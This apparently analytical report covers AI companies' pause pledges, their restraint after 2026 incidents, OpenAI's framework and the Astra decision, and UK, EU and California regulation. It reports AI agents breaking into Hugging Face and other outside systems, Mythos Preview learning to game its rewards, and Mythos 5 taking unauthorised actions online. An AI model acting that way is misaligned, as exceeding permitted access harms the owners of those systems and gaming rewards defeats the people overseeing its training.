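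The difference probably arises because describing a risk better takes staff time, while pausing a leading model could cause a company to lose its market position. A company under competitive pressure therefore has much more reason to drop a promise to pause than to shorten its list of risks.

The law seems to have pushed companies toward fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds. Companies added most to the parts of their frameworks that officials were about to examine, as the bargaining model would predict. They may also have made these additions because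 they had learned more about the risks, and the evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

xAI also published a fuller framework, but it fell from fourth place to seventh in the index. The institute found no procedure for how a breach of xAI's thresholds would affect decisions about release.

Legal liability may have encouraged some of the retreat, since companies have a reason to promise less once a state can enforce their frameworks, as California can under SB 53. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, two months before it dropped the pause. Stelling and colleagues considered that framework less comprehensive than the voluntary policy, as one would expect from careful legal drafting. But liability under SB 53 cannot explain OpenAI's clause, which appeared five months before the governor signed the law. Competition is a better explanation for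 that clause, since it explicitly concerns rivals.

Models had also become more capable. In 2023, promises to pause applied to systems that might exist one day. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and a pause was no longer a remote possibility. Companies began to rewrite the pause pledge at about the time it became harder to keep, as the theory of voluntary deals would predict. Competition made it harder still, so the two explanations are compatible.

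If companies abandoned the pause mainly because of competition, they should be willing to accept one that applies to everybody. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that each made this conditional on other companies stopping at the same time, under identical terms that outsiders could verify, and that none offered to go first. These conditions are consistent with the companies' explanation. But a conditional pause is also easy to endorse when no such agreement exists, and the companies did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

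## Company restraint during the AI incidents of 2026

In the first half of 2026, no leading AI company offered to pause before its rivals did. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally stopped part of its work after AI agents from several companies had entered outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and by late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had reported similar cases, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. No federal AI law required any of them to slow down, so their responses are a fair test of how much companies will give up voluntarily.

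### What the companies stopped

OpenAI acted first. Right after the break-in, it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

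OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not quantify them. It did say that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Anthropic reported its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and had briefly paused its own tests too. It had also stopped using its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August.

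Some of Anthropic's restraint came before the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after finding that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

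OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI said the suspension hurt its competitive position and that it could not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

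That decision is stronger evidence of restraint than the extra safeguards of 2025, which companies added to models they then released. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and a customer whose AI agent broke into a supplier's computers would probably blame OpenAI. Withholding a model from the public also leaves its developer free to use it internally. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies withheld new capabilities, the public would see a slowdown while the companies' own models kept improving.

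Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

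A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. It probably hurts Anthropic less than this suggests, because the company can use the computers and staff for other work in the meantime, including improving the models it already sells. Still, a company that cared only about staying ahead would not have chosen the delay unless it expected something in return.

### The Astra decision and OpenAI's framework

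OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, allow a closer comparison of the company's promises with its conduct. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

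A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-defended web browser and run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

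The table compares the main clauses of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the company's own account of what it did.

| Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's conduct, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold | Tightened its controls when it could not yet rule out Critical |
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for that level | Paused the Astra work that fell below its new security requirements and continued the rest |
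| Sufficiently minimise risks during development, whatever the release plans | Monitored all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security controls |
| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a revision on 18 August, but used the 2025 threshold on 1 September |
| Possibly lower safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | Announced no such reduction |
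| Publish information about tests and safeguards for major releases | Published a summary before release and promised details at launch |

The halting clause is the hardest to judge. The framework sets out detailed practices for the lower "High" level but none for Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out this gap. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it filled the gap. OpenAI could answer that the duty began only when it concluded that Astra was Critical, and that its new requirements were in place by then.

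The dates are only partial evidence that OpenAI followed the clause. On 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, and four days later it announced that Astra was Critical. It outlined its new requirements but gave no test that an outsider could use to judge whether they met a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore did part of what the clause says, but nobody outside the company can establish whether it did all of it.

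The decision to release Astra depended even more on judgement, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without giving a number. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems might have blocked the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI considered this protection good enough, but a more cautious company could have delayed the release under the same requirement.

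OpenAI did plan to limit access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, offering them first to a small group of testers and expanding access for defensive work later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Such interruptions annoy customers, which hurts a company that sells AI agents for long tasks.

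Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not include the group's recommendation, which would show whether it wanted a longer halt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cited a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the framework, in July. OpenAI denied this.

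### The promise of embedded evaluators

*External evaluators*, bodies outside a company that test its models or check its safeguards, could settle some of these questions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. As a first step, he promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

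Letting an evaluator work inside the company would be a much larger concession than letting outsiders test a finished model. At OpenAI, such an evaluator could have seen whether the new requirements were ready when the company restarted training on 28 August. But the evaluator could also learn trade secrets, discover a problem just before a profitable release, or contradict the company in public.

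The value of the promise depends on details that a short pledge can leave out. Anthropic or OpenAI could choose a friendly evaluator, pay it and decide what it may publish. Employee-level access wouldn't make the evaluator independent, since employees see a great deal but are usually bound to keep it secret. To judge whether a company kept its promise, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, when they started and on what terms the company could dismiss them. The evaluators would also need the right to publish findings without the company's consent.

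In August Anthropic had already said it planned a more limited outside check, working with METR on an independent review of its incidents. But a review of known incidents begins after something has gone wrong and covers only what the company has found or admitted. When OpenAI explained in November how it decides whether a model may advance, it named as possible reviewers its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee, both within the company.

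By the end of November, Amodei wanted the law to require embedded evaluators, one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The main weakness of the September pledge was that a company could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. A legal duty would remove that option and put rivals that had never made the pledge under the same scrutiny.

### How the incidents came to light

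The companies' openness about their pauses contrasts with how some of the incidents became public. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI said its models were responsible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

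Outsiders also reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, wrote that the methods resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. A company's list of its own incidents is therefore a minimum count, and even experts sometimes cannot tell who was responsible for an incident.

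Companies may also disclose incidents late because they have not searched for them, as Anthropic's three cases show. Anthropic found them in July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,000 test runs. Until then, it had watched some high-risk tests as they happened but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. A company in that position can honestly report no incidents for months. A promise to report incidents is therefore worth little unless the company also promises to search for them, which costs money, as OpenAI's 20% estimate suggests.

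### Why the companies held back

Written commitments explain some of the restraint. OpenAI's steps on 7 August followed the order in its framework, which the company cited as its guide. But the framework did not require OpenAI to pause training after a break-in by a different model, and the company said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing text.

Anthropic's restraint was more surprising, because in February it had dropped its promise to pause when it lacked a significant lead. Nine months later it postponed its next model because its safeguards were not good enough, which is close to what the promise would have required. Anthropic evidently did not need the promise in order to pause. But without it, Anthropic can choose when to pause and for how long, and outsiders can no longer cite the promise to object if it goes ahead.

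Reputation and legal liability probably mattered more in July and August. Breaking into a computer system is already illegal in many countries, although courts have not settled how far a developer is liable for what an AI agent does on its own. Trump had pointed out that the government already had criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of them by September. A company worried about lawsuits and bad publicity would concentrate on preventing another break-in. OpenAI largely did so, isolating its research systems and training frontier models without live internet access.

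Engineers who only wanted to prevent the next accident would favor the same measures, so the measures do not show whether the motive was fear of liability or concern about safety. Anthropic's work in the spring is better evidence of motive, because it came before the incidents and the public attention they brought. Even that work was partly in Anthropic's commercial interest, since a model that learns to cheat in training is worth less to customers, and better security protects the company's most valuable property from theft.

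Staff pressure had some effect at OpenAI, where researchers' concerns preceded the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra. The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence that such pressure led to restraint. Anthropic said on 31 August that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had recently signed the letter, which called for greater coordination on pacing. By then both companies had already paused work. The signatories were also asking for the industry to coordinate, not for one employer to stop alone, and because some senior leaders signed, the letter is hard to describe as a revolt against management.

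Investors could push companies toward restraint or away from it. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. An industry-wide slowdown benefits the leader because its rivals have less chance to catch up. Alberto mentioned in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* the cynical reading that the September essay was marketing for the share sale, but he took Amodei at his word.

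These objections count more against the call for a joint slowdown than against Anthropic's own delay. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. If it had wanted to impress investors with its caution, it could have announced the delay before the sale. It may have waited because it feared investors would dislike the news, or it may have only just made the decision. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided "recently", and the exact date would help to distinguish these explanations.

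The prospect of regulation explains the companies' restraint in November better than it explains the first pauses in August. When those pauses began, Congress was not close to passing a law on frontier AI. State and European rules existed, but in May OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document matching its practices to those rules, and had said that its main framework included practices beyond what the law required. California could seek at most $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. By late November, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and a company could reasonably expect lawmakers to ask what it had done.

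Of the two companies' proposals of 30 November, OpenAI's fits the theory of forestalling better. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block the release of a dangerous model, and even its training or internal use. That would be an odd way to avoid strict rules, though it might suit a company that already meets most of them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but did not say who would enforce them or what governments would do.

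OpenAI also suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not capture some kinds of improvement. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. If lawmakers accepted such a standard in place of a statute, companies would measure their own compliance, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care.

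If companies made burdensome concessions without a legislative threat or a payment, that would suggest the bargaining model was missing something important. The summer of 2026 comes close to such a case, but the companies were not making concessions to a government. The break-ins had made it riskier to carry on as before, because companies could face lawsuits, lose trust and upset their staff, so precautions became more attractive by comparison. Companies may therefore restrain themselves without any threat of a law when the danger is visible and they would be blamed for it. This is less reassuring for harms that nobody can trace to a particular developer, or that happen only once.

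Comparing companies would help to identify the strongest cause. All four companies had models that entered outside systems, which gave them reason to worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, but they differed in their written commitments, their staff and their plans to sell shares. Internal records of who proposed and opposed each pause would help even more. Anthropic's planned restart in January will provide another test. If its safeguards are not ready by then and a rival has just released a better model, a further delay would be hard to explain as publicity.

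## Britain without an AI statute and the European Union with one

After companies' AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, the chair of Britain's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what companies had to report after such an incident. The European Commission had already questioned the companies directly through formal requests under the AI Act. Britain had no comparable law, though its government had promised one two years earlier.

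### The bill that Britain promised

In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. It later told a committee of MPs that it agreed AI needed its own legislation, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to consult shortly on binding rules and said it would give its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, a statutory basis.

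The planned bill was narrow and would have required companies to submit models like those behind ChatGPT to the institute for testing, which several already did voluntarily. By June 2025 ministers had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid deterring investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, instead planned a "comprehensive" law for the next session of Parliament. That law would also cover copyright, over which AI companies were in dispute with musicians and other artists, so mandatory testing of frontier models now depended on resolving a much harder issue.

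*The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, complained that there was still no bill and no consultation some 20 months after the original promise. In August 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister, Narayan said that Britain could legislate if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* called this one of the clearest signs yet that ministers were prepared to act.

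Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses, wanted more than a conditional warning. On 14 September it called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mostly about how organisations use AI, for example to profile prisoners or flag workers for discipline. But the committee also found that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor stop a release that posed an unacceptable risk. It wanted to put more responsibility on developers, who can often pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

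The proposal had critics. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warned that a single regulator might not know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. That objection is weaker for frontier models, because a specialist body could regulate a handful of developers without overseeing every hospital that uses AI.

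In October, Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the government had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A second parliamentary committee, which covers business and technology, then called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. It proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training and ban deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

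Burnham gave the government's latest position on 30 November. He told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also wanted other countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked rather than required the companies to be transparent and work with the institute.

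A cybersecurity bill already before Parliament would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the bill might therefore require the hospital, but not the agent's developer, to report it.

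Unlike Trump, British ministers have repeatedly threatened to legislate since 2024. But after two years of promises without a draft bill, companies had reason to think a law unlikely. They may have changed their minds in the autumn, after the break-ins and the two committees' reports.

### What the AI Security Institute gets by agreement

The institute tests models because developers let it. In August Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, assessing its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and how well its safeguards worked. In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that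 it had also tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

This access gives the government information, such as the institute's finding about Mythos 5's unauthorised actions online, that it could not get from published reports. In a letter on 29 November, the institute warned Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. He read out parts of the letter to MPs, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. Officials would find it harder to know when to act if they had only the companies' word for such trends.

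However, the institute's access has never been secure. AI companies agreed to testing before release at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By the following spring, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried by Politico reports that the institute had been unable to test some models. "Before release" is also vague. It could mean two months or two days, and the institute can find much less in two days.

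In the clearest refusal, in September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model.

The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from Britain until the American government, which has its own testing agreements with developers, had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to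 Bloomberg. By Narayan's speech in October, the institute was again getting major American models before release, though possibly later than it used to.

Even with full access, the institute can only advise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The lack of guaranteed action may be the most serious gap, because a company is most likely to reject advice that would be expensive to follow.

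### The hold-up problem

Economists speak of a *hold-up problem* when one side makes an investment that would lose most of its value if the other side walked away. Suppose a factory builds a railway to the only mine that can supply it. The mine can then raise its prices, because the railway is useless without the mine's ore. The AI Security Institute has made a similar investment by hiring specialists and building tests for frontier models, and it would lose much of its value if developers stopped sharing their models. A government that wants to keep this access therefore has a reason not to upset the developers.

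A calculation shows how this could stop a worthwhile bill. Suppose voluntary access is worth 10 a year to the government and access guaranteed by law would be worth 12. A bill would take two years and have a 60% chance of passing. If it failed, voluntary access would continue. The table gives the government's expected total over ten years.

| Situation | No bill | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cooperate while Parliament considers the bill | 100 | 109.6 |
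| Companies cut access to 4 a year during those two years | 100 | 97.6 |
| As above, but voluntary access is worth only 8 a year | 80 | 91.2 |

In the first case, the government should introduce the bill. In the second, it does better not to, so the companies can prevent the bill without cutting access, as long as ministers believe they would cut it. In the third, voluntary access is so unreliable that the government should introduce the bill even if the companies retaliate.

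There is little evidence that developers have threatened to stop cooperating with Britain's institute. Ministers reportedly postponed the bill because of concerns about investment and relations with Washington. Companies that stopped cooperating would also lose the institute's expert testing and results that customers may trust more than the companies' own. Even without a threat, the prospect of losing the companies' cooperation could still influence ministers.

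The events of September are closer to the third case. Britain had delayed its bill partly to keep in step with the Trump administration, and 15 months later that administration interrupted Britain's access anyway. Washington might have treated Britain more harshly if it had passed an AI law. But if a government gives up a law to protect its access, that access should at least be dependable, and Britain's was not.

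A statute would have been of limited help. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. Parliament could also make testing a condition, and few developers would want to give up British customers. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so it had no British sales of the model to lose. A British law also could not have made the White House change its mind.

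The business committee proposed keeping the institute separate from the new regulator. The institute could then keep working with developers as a scientific adviser while another body made the decisions they disliked. This would only partly solve the hold-up problem, because developers would know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator. The committee also wanted a legal right of access to models, which would address the problem more directly.

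### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documents, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

The second level is for models that could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Their developers must also:

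- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce the risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers that run it against attack.

A company still has these duties if it publishes its model's weights for anyone to use. Some open models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but models with systemic risk are not, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

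The duties began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before enforcement could begin. The largest developers already had a legal duty to reduce the risk of losing control of their models, so having a statute was evidently not enough to prevent the break-in. This case does not show whether an actively enforced statute would have done better.

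### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts after consultation and published on 10 July 2025, provides the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models.

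A company that signs the Code gets a recognised way to show that it is obeying the law. The Commission said it would concentrate on checking whether signatories followed the Code, and might take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that did not sign would have to show in some other way that they complied, and could expect more questions. Signing does not exempt a company from its legal duties.

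The Code and the White House commitments are both voluntary, but an American company that refused to sign in 2023 had no legal duty to do anything instead. A company that rejects the Code still has to meet the Act's requirements, because the law is already in force in Europe. In the bargaining model, the chance of a law is then 1, and a company is only choosing the cheaper way to comply.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty is odd, because a main purpose of the Code was to clarify for developers what would satisfy the regulator. His other objection is more serious, because if the drafters had added duties that legislators never approved, companies would have been under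 pressure to accept them.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to find its own way of meeting the duties on transparency and copyright. The Code may have hurried along xAI's overdue safety framework, which came out within weeks of signing, but a company can sign a chapter on safety without having good safeguards.

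The Code also became weaker during drafting. In March 2025 the third draft moved several risks, including large-scale discrimination, to a list that companies could choose whether to consider. The final version requires companies to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, but have more freedom to decide which ones matter. The Commission's own list of large-scale harms under the Act also includes threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The final version of the Code requires tests by outside evaluators, unless a company has searched for qualified ones and found none.

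Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the large developers had separate workshops with the drafters and more influence than other participants did. Some contact was unavoidable because developers know most about how their models work, but they also had an obvious interest in lighter requirements. The toughest-firm result suggests why a code that needs many signatures tends to become weaker. In this case, the Commission could go ahead after Meta refused to sign because the Act applied to the company regardless.

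### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order corrections. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

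The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, some concerned safety: how companies protected their models and monitored them after release, and whether independent outsiders evaluated them. The Commission did not name the recipients, which included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

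Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a full summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The large number of companies that missed a public deadline, which had applied to new models for a year, suggests that many developers did not take the duty seriously until the Commission could fine them.

A request must include a warning that the company can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. A panel of 60 scientists advises the office, which in September was building secure facilities for its own tests. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had taken no enforcement action against the frontier developers beyond requesting information. Arab48 noted that the requests did not in themselves establish any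 breach.

The Commission has used other digital laws more forcefully. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into X over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These cases make a large fine under the AI Act more believable, but it is much easier to show that a search result is unfair than that a test for loss of control is inadequate.

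### Delayed products and delayed rules

Companies often say that European law keeps new products from European customers. In 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, in a dispute mainly over data protection. Neither case shows how burdensome the AI Act's duties on frontier models are. Those duties could still delay a release, since good tests take time, and legislators may have wanted that kind of delay.

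American policy can also keep new models out of Europe. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. The AI Act may therefore have nothing to do with a new model's absence from the European market.

Critics on the other side complain that political pressure has weakened the Act. They have a strong case on *high-risk systems*, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for most of these systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. A company that had ignored the original dates lost nothing. But the same amendments banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. Both laws and voluntary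 commitments can be weakened, but amending the Act took a public vote, while Anthropic was able to drop its pause pledge on its own.

### What each government can demand

The table compares legal powers over developers of the most advanced models at the start of December 2026, leaving aside what the companies provide voluntarily.

| Demand | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on a model's risks and safeguards | Can ask | Can require, with fines for misleading answers |
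| Access to test a model | Can ask | Can require if the documents are insufficient |
| Report of a serious incident | Can ask | Required by law |
| Stronger safeguards | Can ask | Can require |
| Withdrawal of a model from sale | Can ask | Can require in extreme cases |

The table would look very different if it showed what each government had received. By September, Britain had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and its institute had three years of experience, while the Commission was still building its own facilities. The Commission's power to demand a model is of little use until its staff can find problems the developer missed.

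Britain has voluntary access to Western developers, while the Commission's requests in August also went to Chinese companies. A developer with no relationship with the British government has little reason to give it early access to its models. The business committee was particularly worried about Chinese models with published weights, which are cheap to adopt and hard to control after release.

The EU's power is also limited, because the Act's duties fall mainly on companies that offer their models in Europe. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. But the threat of a European sales ban has little force if a developer offers a model only to American customers or keeps it for its own staff. The Commission would have had much the same difficulty with Mythos 5.1 as Britain did.

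Suppose a developer plans to sell a model in both Britain and the European Union. A week before release, the AI Security Institute discovers that the model can attack power grids, but the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. British officials can try to persuade the developer, tell the public or ask Washington for help. The Commission could order the developer to fix the problem or take the model off the market, though it might first learn of the danger from British officials.

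## State laws in the United States and the dispute over federal preemption

The United States, like Britain, has no national statute on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Companies that faced little threat of legislation from Congress still had to deal with the states, especially California, where 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based, according to the state's governor.

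### California's two bills

The California legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the bill also required yearly outside audits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, argued that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

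OpenAI and other large technology companies fought SB 1047, saying it would hold back the AI economy. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". He vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

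The companies had defeated one bill but still faced the threat of another. Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations.

SB 53 became much weaker shortly before it passed. An analysis for state Assembly members, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 recent changes. The table shows the most important ones.

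| Subject | Before the amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
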